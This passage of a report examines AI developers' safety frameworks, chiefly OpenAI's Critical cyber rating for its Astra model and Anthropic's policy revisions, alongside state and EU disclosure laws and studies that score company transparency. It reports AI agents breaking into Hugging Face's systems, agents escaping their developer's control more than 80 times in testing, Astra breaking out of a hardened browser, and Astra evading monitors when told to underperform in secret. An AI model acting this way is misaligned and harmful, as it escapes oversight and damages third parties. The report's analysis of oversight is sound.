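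At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards and recommends what to do. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, and may do so without the group's participation. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive decided together with a "Responsible Scaling Officer". In both companies, the person answerable for the launch has a deciding vote on whether the model is safe enough to launch.

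For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results in each tracked area and its reasons for going ahead. It may redact or summarise these to protect safety or intellectual property. Employees can ask for a summary of the results and the advisory group's recommendation, so people who know the model well may notice if the public account is too favourable.

Outside review is mostly at the company's discretion. OpenAI will bring in independent testers if it thinks a release warrants deeper testing and if such testing is "available and feasible". METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the findings before publication. METR disclosed both conditions at the top of its post, but readers can't know what a less constrained evaluator would have written.

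Outside assessors' access has improved in 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which studied whether AI agents might act against their developers' wishes. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organisations would work on site. The protocols for this work cover the areas where an invited inspector is weakest: disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication.

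### One threshold, from definition to release

OpenAI has used its Critical threshold only once, for Astra's cyber abilities. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had no such model and expected to update the framework before it did.

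On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all the model's work as an agent, including in training. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also committed to slowing development until it had the right safeguards.

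During an earlier cybersecurity test, other OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that the largest planned training run was still on hold. It also estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. A company that regarded its framework as mere paperwork would hardly have accepted these delays and the extra computing.

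OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had reported before. In trials run by experts, the model broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. On a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

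OpenAI did not argue that a browser and an operating system are not "many" critical systems, though a company trying to avoid the threshold could have. This is probably the best evidence that a developer will apply an inconvenient threshold to its own product.

However, the rating had milder consequences than its definition suggested. OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls, resumed the large training run on 28 August, and released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning and two days after confirming the rating. Whether this amounted to the promised halt depends on when OpenAI had "specified" adequate safeguards, which the framework leaves to OpenAI to decide. The 2025 text lists detailed security controls for High models but has no such list for Critical ones. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework, but it rated Astra against the existing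 wording.

The evidence on safeguards has the same problem. When OpenAI ran tests with tricks designed to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the framework, each safeguard should have an "efficacy threshold", but the announcement doesn't include a minimum acceptable refusal rate. Other safeguards, such as automated filters and restricted access to the most advanced cyber functions, would block some of the remaining 8.5%. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, so the company accepted possible disruption for its customers.

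OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that its model Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told Astra to underperform in secret, it often escaped detection, and OpenAI concluded in the system card that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably. This weakens the case for any rating that rests on a low score, although OpenAI did not find Astra underperforming in secret without being told to in those tests. Britain's AI Security Institute also found abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, but it had too little time to finish testing the model as an agent, which is how Astra would do the most damage if it went wrong.

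### How the texts changed between 2023 and 2026

Anthropic published the first of these safety frameworks in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three have since rewritten their frameworks, and Anthropic went from version 3.0 to 3.4 between February and July 2026.

Some of the promises became firmer. The early frameworks dealt mainly with people misusing a released model. OpenAI's 2025 version added safeguards against a model acting against its developers' intentions, including while it is still in internal use. Google DeepMind's third version, from September 2025, extended its safety reviews to some large internal deployments and added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. In 2026, Anthropic committed to publishing Risk Reports every few months, with outside review in some cases.

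OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025. The 2023 version had tracked it, with a Critical threshold for content that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed society-wide solutions, and said it would address the issue through its usage policies. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replied that the need for a response from society does not excuse the company from making its own. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written for legal compliance, includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation.

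Another change at OpenAI is harder to classify. Under the 2023 rules, staff reran the capability tests on a model with its safeguards switched on, and the company could release the model only if it scored "medium" or lower. OpenAI later called this method flawed, with good reason, because a model may refuse every question in a test and still give harmful answers to a persistent attacker. The new method of assessing each safeguard separately is more scientifically sound, but it replaced a fairly simple rule with a judgment about whether the risk is "sufficiently" small. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the rewrite as setting stronger requirements for what "sufficiently" small means.

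Anthropic loosened the central promise of its safety framework in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separated what the company would do on its own from what it recommended for the whole industry, and moved many of the strictest safeguards into the recommendations. Anthropic would still delay its work in some circumstances, chiefly if it judged both that it was ahead of other developers and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

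Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked, improve what hadn't and make its decisions more transparent. It argued that tests often hadn't shown clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet the highest security standards alone. It also thought the world might be less safe if a careful developer stopped while others carried on.

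Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI now all make some of their safeguards depend on what their rivals do. Google DeepMind warned in 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic's policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. OpenAI's clause, the most detailed of the three, lets it lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

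These conditions are less restrictive than they look. Once a rival has released a dangerous model with weak safeguards, anyone who wants to misuse such a model can already do so, and a second one adds less risk. The worse the rival behaves, the easier the first condition is to meet. Staying "more protective" than a careless company is also easy. If several developers had the same clause, each could respond to the previous developer's cut in safeguards with a smaller cut of its own, and standards would fall step by step without anyone breaking a promise. OpenAI's announcements about Astra did not invoke the clause.

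### Learning from experience or moving the line

The companies describe these revisions as learning, and a good deal supports that description. In 2023, nobody had run a frontier developer under such a policy, and some of the early rules were bad. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies, says one aim was to create "forcing functions". If a company had declared that it couldn't safely train a model without certain protections, its staff would hurry to build them. On this view, a policy that demands the impossible no longer motivates anybody, and the company will either ignore it or pretend to comply.

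*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, largely accepts that argument. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company wouldn't follow. It also welcomes the new roadmap and Risk Reports, but notes that they still rely mostly on self-reporting. Its main concern is that other developers will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return.

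Critics suspect that companies weaken their safety requirements when a model is close to triggering them. The timing of some changes supports this suspicion. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, narrowed the security standard for the next safety level so that the company no longer had to protect its model weights against employees with access to the systems that process them. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that level. But Anthropic applied the level as a precaution, without having established that the model needed it, and so adopted the narrowed standard earlier than its policy strictly required.

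Developers have been worse at keeping promises to write the next set of rules in advance. In 2023, Anthropic committed to defining the tests for its fourth safety level before it trained a model at the third, but the October 2024 version of its framework omitted the promise. OpenAI expected to update its framework before it had a Critical model, but announced the update after it had one. These failures are awkward because a threshold is meant to settle the response while the company has no product waiting to launch. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published 25 days after Astra's release, reported that the company was still working on a framework for the safety documents it thought should come before any further frontier training run.

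The cases suggest that developers are more willing to admit that a model has crossed a threshold than to hold it back for that reason. The admission still has value, since it led OpenAI to spend money on monitoring and to delay a product. But it falls short of what the companies promised in Seoul, which was to hold back a model if they couldn't keep the risk below the threshold. The Astra case doesn't prove that OpenAI broke that promise, because OpenAI judged that its safeguards were good enough, though nobody outside the company had the authority to challenge that judgment.

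### States and developers side by side

AI developers have more control over their self-assessments than governments have over a UNESCO or OECD questionnaire. Developers choose the risks, write the tests, set the pass marks and revise all three, sometimes shortly before they need the result. Governments can easily overrate themselves in their answers, but they can't delete a question about redress because the answer would be embarrassing, or decide that "Planned" counts as "Implemented" for everyone. Developers are also hard to compare because each defines its own levels. For example, "Critical" at OpenAI and a "Critical Capability Level" at Google DeepMind mean different things.

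There are exceptions on both sides. Canada's government wrote the questionnaire that its own departments answer, and METR and the G7 countries have each put a questionnaire to developers. Developers' frameworks also have an advantage over the state questionnaires, because they attach a consequence to a bad answer. A ministry that ticks "No" loses very little, while a developer that rates its own model as Critical may have to delay a product worth billions of dollars. This makes an honest answer more useful to the public, but it also gives the developer a stronger incentive to answer dishonestly.

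| | State questionnaires | Developers' safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the questions** | An international body such as UNESCO or the OECD | The developer, which also sets the pass marks and can change them |
| **Who answers** | Officials; for UNESCO's readiness assessment, a national team with a consultant | The developer's own staff, usually for each major model |
| **Who reads the answers** | Anyone, for UNESCO's published country reports; only the respondent, for the OECD's toolkit, unless it shares them | Company leaders and the board in full; the public in system cards and reports, with redactions |
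| **Who checks** | Often nobody with a mandate to verify; critics on a UNESCO national team can object to the draft | Testers whom the developer invites, often under confidentiality agreements; watchdogs working from public documents |
| **What follows a bad answer** | Advice, a roadmap and perhaps aid; no penalty | More safeguards, a delay or a halt, as the developer's leaders decide; in California, a possible fine for breaking its own framework |

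## Laws that require developers to report on themselves

Since January 2026, a large developer that ignores its own safety framework has risked a fine under California's SB 53, where previously it risked only its reputation. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the text, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The law sets no danger thresholds and prescribes no safeguards, so the company still chooses what to promise. New York and Illinois have passed laws on the same model, and the European Union achieves a similar result by different means.

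### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

Their frameworks have to describe how they approach ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside assessors, the security of model weights and the risks of using their models internally. A description is easy to supply, and a company that wrote that it consults outside assessors "where appropriate" would arguably have covered that subject without promising anything.

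When a large developer releases a new model, it also has to publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders took part, which it can do in a system card. Other reports go only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include summaries of the risks from internal use, due every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer picks, and notices of critical safety incidents, due within 15 days of discovery. Both are exempt from California's public records law. Officials may pass the incident reports on to the legislature, but they only have to send it a yearly report with anonymised totals, starting in 2027.

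A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, and a large developer may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exemption doesn't cover breaking the framework, which is a separate violation. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, a court that thought OpenAI had honestly misread an ambiguous document could clear it of making a misleading statement and still find that it had failed to comply.

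Either violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that misleads the public breaks the law but can't be fined under that clause.

SB 53 also lets developers change their frameworks, as long as they publish and justify any material change within 30 days. As written, the law would allow a company to drop an inconvenient safeguard, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later without violating the framework in force at the time. Critics can at least dispute the published justification, which no company was required to give before.

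*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says that under SB 53 the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify what they say. The verification part is much less developed, as SB 53 gives no official a routine right to test a model, read the raw results or visit the company. Developers do have to keep unredacted copies of their published documents for five years, so an investigator could subpoena them. The report concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

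### New York's regulator and Illinois's auditors

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was originally stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to the online reference site AI Law Wiki. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports. New York also penalises developers that make misleading statements or fail to follow their own frameworks.

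The main difference is a new office inside New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the office can write rules and enforce some of the duties itself, while the attorney general enforces others. Its rules could specify what a risk summary must contain, which California leaves vague. It is not yet known whether the office will do this, since the law takes effect only in January 2027.

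Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring a yearly independent audit, which neither California nor New York requires, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Advocates had pushed for audits in those states too, but both states dropped the provision (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*). The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, but its framework and audit requirements begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

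Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that passed the Senate, the developer hires and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, though the developer may insist that the auditor read it on the premises and take no notes. The auditor must sign a report that states whether the developer "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

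The audit would catch a company that promised a test and never ran it, but it would do little about one that promised an easy test and passed it, because the auditor judges compliance with the law and the company's framework, and the law doesn't say how hard the tests must be. State officials get only a redacted copy of the report, even if they ask for more, so they could know less about a breach than the auditor the company paid.

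### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, whatever their revenue. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

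The Act leaves most of the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs can use the code to show that it obeys the Act, while one that refuses, as Meta did, has to show this some other way. Under the code's chapter on safety and security, each company writes its own framework, much as in California, but sends it to the Commission's AI Office, together with a report on each model before release. The public may see less than in California, because signatories publish summaries only as far as this helps to assess or reduce the risks. They also have to bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have looked and found nobody suitable.

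A company that breaks its framework does not commit an offence by doing so, but it loses its easiest way to prove that it is obeying the Act. Giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request is an offence, as is refusing access to a model. The AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it, and can ask for the source code. SB 53 gives no Californian official comparable powers. The Commission has been able to fine these developers only since August 2026.

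| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit in 2028 | August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Much the same | Much the same | Developers of models presumed risky above 10²⁵ operations |
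| **What they publish** | Framework and a report on each new model | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries, where publication helps to manage the risk |
| **Misleading statement** | Offence, unless reasonable and in good faith | Offence | Offence, unless reasonable and in good faith | Offence in reply to a Commission request |
| **Broken framework** | Offence | Offence | Offence | Not in itself |
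| **Highest fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Who can inspect** | Nobody routinely; the attorney general by subpoena | No required auditor; a new state office can make rules | An auditor whom the developer hires | The AI Office and experts it appoints |

### California's first cases

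California has not announced any fine under SB 53. After the Midas Project complained about GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, state officials told Fortune (2026) that they could not confirm or deny an investigation. The watchdog complained again in September, alleging that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including on loss of control, but had not done so for its Astra models (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026). This allegation is easier to test than the first, because anyone can check whether a document is missing.

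In the most serious incident of the year, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) explains that SB 53 didn't cover the attack. Under the law's definitions, stolen model weights or a loss of control count as critical safety incidents only if somebody is hurt or killed. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its own developer can also qualify, if this materially increases a catastrophic risk. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told Pho that leaving out attacks like this one was a mistake.

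The attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated anyway and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. On 16 November, he sued the company in San Francisco, as Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance on its title page, but the accusations resemble the offences in SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to test its models in secure environments under constant oversight, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". No court has ruled on these allegations.

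The complaint also suggests how much a subpoena can add to a voluntary report. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But Bonta says the company otherwise handed over little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If that's right, even an official with legal powers may have to go to court to learn more than the company chooses to disclose.

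### Whether deception law reaches safety statements

The US has no federal equivalent of SB 53, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in any industry. It began looking into Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026. On 14 October it sent each company a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena, of more than 50 pages. According to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026), the agency wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. Investigators would need both kinds of documents to compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew.

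There is a precedent for holding companies to policies they wrote themselves. Since the late 1990s, the FTC has brought deception cases against companies that broke their own privacy policies, often when no law required them to have one. A safety framework is likewise a public promise about how a company will behave.

A framework is less clearly a promise to consumers. Under the FTC's usual test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A bank choosing a model for its fraud department may well care whether the developer can contain its agents, but someone using a chatbot to plan meals has probably never opened a system card. The incidents also involved models not yet released to customers, and some of the victims had no dealings with the developer. For those victims, the FTC might do better to argue unfairness,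 which covers substantial injuries that people can't reasonably avoid. A promise to reduce risks "sufficiently" is also as hard to prove false under deception law as under SB 53.

On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably remain under disproportionate government scrutiny, and said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would "engage constructively". In its demands, the FTC accuses neither company of breaking the law. If a case follows, a court may have to decide whether safety statements count as claims to consumers. A ruling that they do would cover developers in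 every state, while the opposite ruling would leave the matter largely to the states.

### Employees as a check

Someone who ran a safety test can tell whether the published summary is accurate, but an outside reader usually can't. SB 53 therefore forbids developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and, in most cases, share the reports with directors every quarter.

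In court, an employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer then has to prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have punished the employee anyway. Shifting the burden of proof helps the employee, because the developer usually holds the records of why it fired somebody.

The protection, however, covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who came across a suppressed test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. Employees are also protected only if they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with authority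 to deal with the problem. The Illinois bill has a similar list but adds the state's emergency management agency.

Neither list includes outside evaluators, which may matter for a dispute at OpenAI. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides. OpenAI said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with the outside evaluator METR. He said that talking to METR was his job.

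Both accounts could be partly true. A company has good reason to control information about unreleased models, especially ones that can break into other people's computers, and an employee can mishandle secrets while trying to help an evaluator. But an evaluator who hears only from approved staff, in approved terms, is partly relying on the company's self-report. If the researchers were dismissed because of the messages to METR, the new protections in SB 53 would probably not apply. The three researchers wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If their former colleagues have become more cautious, the company loses some of its internal check, even if it was right to fire the three researchers.

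### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such a tool must get an independent audit for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's rules, this broadly means that the tool's score must decide the outcome, outweigh every other factor or override a conclusion that people have reached. The employer initially decides whether its tool meets this test. If its recruiters see a score but say that they weigh it equally with the interview, the employer can conclude that it doesn't need an audit.

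For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (under 5%) and transparency notices from 13. The title refers to how little the researchers could conclude from the other websites. An employer with no audit online may have broken the law, may not use the kind of software the law covers, or may have decided that its software isn't covered.

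Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, the level below which American employment lawyers often see a warning sign. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, so if a tool picks 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The tools may have been fair, but an employer that got a ratio of 0.6 would have had a strong reason to decide that the law didn't apply to it. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion over whether the law applied to them may explain the high ratios.

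The New York State Comptroller's audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), supports the suspicion that some of the silence was non-compliance. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Few complaints are to be expected when applicants may not know that software has scored them. Complaining was also difficult, because the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools.

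The newer AI laws leave less room for argument over who is covered, because they use numerical thresholds for computing power and revenue. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to SB 53's definitions, it must consider whether outsiders could verify those figures. But a developer has to publish a new transparency report only for a new or "substantially modified" model, and its own framework describes how it decides whether a modification is substantial. A company could upgrade a model every month, decide each time that the change was too small to report, and publish no new reports. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether it owed one, much as they do with an employer that has no audit on its website.

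## Scoring developers' public documents against their promises

The researchers who looked for bias audits on New York employers' websites couldn't tell an employer breaking the law from one with nothing to audit. AI developers' voluntary promises are similarly hard to check, because most of them concern work that outsiders never see. Several teams have responded by scoring companies on what they publish. This is an outside check, but a limited one, since the companies decide what evidence to publish.

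### From a promise to a score

Researchers first split each promise into narrow yes-or-no questions, called indicators. They search the company's public documents for evidence on each indicator, award a point where they find enough, and add up the points. Some teams then send the company its draft score so it can point out anything they missed.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, applied this method to the eight commitments that companies made from 2023 onwards. They divided the commitments into 30 indicators and scored all 16 signatories on each, giving 480 scores. They counted only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks and news reports. They searched model cards, policies, technical reports and blog posts, and used an AI search tool to look for anything they had missed. Two of them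 scored every item independently and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the rest. Their method section describes no step at which the companies could reply.

One indicator concerns employees who might steal a model. The signatories promised "a robust insider threat detection program", consistent with the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. Wang and colleagues gave the point to companies that ran such a programme for their models or AI services. Anthropic got the point because its safety framework indicated that it had an insider risk programme. Salesforce offers insider threat detection as a service, but it got no point because the researchers found no evidence that it used the service to protect its own AI systems. They found no evidence of a programme at OpenAI. Palantir, a data-analysis company, got the point automatically because, as far as they knew,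 it didn't develop frontier models.

The scoring criterion is weaker than the promise. It omits the word "robust" and the comparison with trade secrets, presumably because an outsider can't judge either from a public document. A company gets the point if it has indicated that a programme exists. Anthropic would have got the same point whether its programme employed fifty investigators or one part-time employee, and would probably have kept it after narrowing its protection against insiders in May 2025.

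### How the signatories scored

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13%), although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Since both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business practices better.

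The companies did best on marking AI-generated sound and pictures, averaging 92%. However, half of them got full marks because they make no models that produce sound or pictures. The other eight averaged 84%, still the highest figure for any commitment.

Companies scored worst on securing model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero. The 17% comes from the paper's summary, but its results section gives 22.9%. The difference seems to come entirely from how Palantir is scored. The average is 17% if Palantir gets zero for weight security and 23% if it gets the full three points by default. Those points also raise its overall score from 37% to 47%. Neither treatment is absurd, but one judgment about whether a promise applies to a company can evidently change the average.

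Some companies lost points because of how they described their work. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no credit for them because it hadn't shown that they covered misuse, harms to society and national security. None of the 16 companies got the point for helping citizens to understand AI. Microsoft and OpenAI might have earned it for their $2 million AI literacy fund if they had described the fund more fully. They described it as improving people's understanding of what AI can do, while the commitment also mentions the technology's nature, limitations and impact.

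Wang and colleagues make three recommendations to governments that negotiate such promises:

- **Be precise.** A commitment should state a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it.
- **Target the right companies.** The White House asked all 16 signatories for essentially the same things, including better security for model weights from companies that mostly don't build models. Its 2024 commitments on sexual images made without consent did better, for example by giving Meta and Microsoft different duties.
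- **Make public verification possible.** Companies could publish a report six months after signing on what they had done about each promise, and whether they had changed anything as a result.

The report after six months would also be a self-report, and it could be as vague as the promise unless governments also followed the first recommendation. Some companies have already published accounts of how they kept the White House commitments, and Wang and colleagues disagreed with parts of those accounts. For instance, Meta counted its public documentation as sharing information with other companies and governments, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing information that wasn't already public.

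### When companies fill in the form themselves

The Foundation Model Transparency Index offers a rough test of whether companies score better when they supply the answers themselves, because the way it collects answers has changed. Foundation models are the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The index has 100 indicators on how a company built its main model, what the model is like and how people use it. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the index and the White House study, which borrowed the index's method.

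In 2023 the index team collected public information on ten companies, which could dispute their scores. The average score was 37 out of 100. In 2024 the team kept the same indicators but had 14 companies write their own reports, and the average rose to 58. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of that rise to the new method, which let companies disclose information that had not been public. Companies released new information on about 17 indicators each, on average.

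For the 2025 edition, the researchers asked 23 companies to write a report, and only seven agreed. One of those that declined thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies selling mainly to businesses, though the three highest scorers all fit that description. The researchers wrote reports for six important companies that hadn't sent one, so 13 companies received a score, and the average fell to 41.

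The reports written by companies scored about twice as high as those written by the researchers. One possible reason is that companies can reveal things that aren't public, such as how they organise the staff who build a model. Another is that companies willing to write a report are more open anyway. Wan and colleagues checked this using six indicators that a company can satisfy only with something public, such as released code or a log of changes to the model. The companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 out of six, and the others 3.5. The gap is much smaller on these indicators, where writing the report gives no advantage, but it doesn't disappear. So both explanations are probably right, although six indicators and 13 companies are limited evidence.

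Companies also gained points by responding to their draft scores. Every company could respond, including those that hadn't written a report, and on average they clarified, corrected or updated 19 answers each. Scores rose by almost ten points on average during this phase, nearly a quarter of the final average. A small part of the increase came from the researchers applying their criteria more consistently.

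The extra points may still have been deserved. The researchers also had an AI agent search for evidence for the six reports they wrote themselves. On average per company, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators, and missed information that they had found on eight. Even a careful team therefore overlooks a lot, and a company can correct this by pointing to the right page. The White House study had no such step, so some of its zeros may reflect evidence that the search missed.

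It is harder to tell whether companies really became more secretive between 2024 and 2025. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, and 55 were new. They also raised their standards. In 2024 a company could get a point for describing its model as capable of "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. The set of companies changed too, with Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI included for the first time.

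Changes in who wrote the reports can't explain the whole decline. Meta wrote its own report in both years and still fell from 60 to 31. Anthropic stopped writing its own and lost only five points, though it participated actively in the response phase. IBM rose from 64 to 95, the highest score in the index's history.

The most convincing evidence of greater secrecy is that some companies stopped answering questions they had answered before. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power. Neither company repeated its disclosure in 2025. These cases are more useful than the fall from 58 to 41 because they don't depend on the average.

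### Grading frameworks and whole companies

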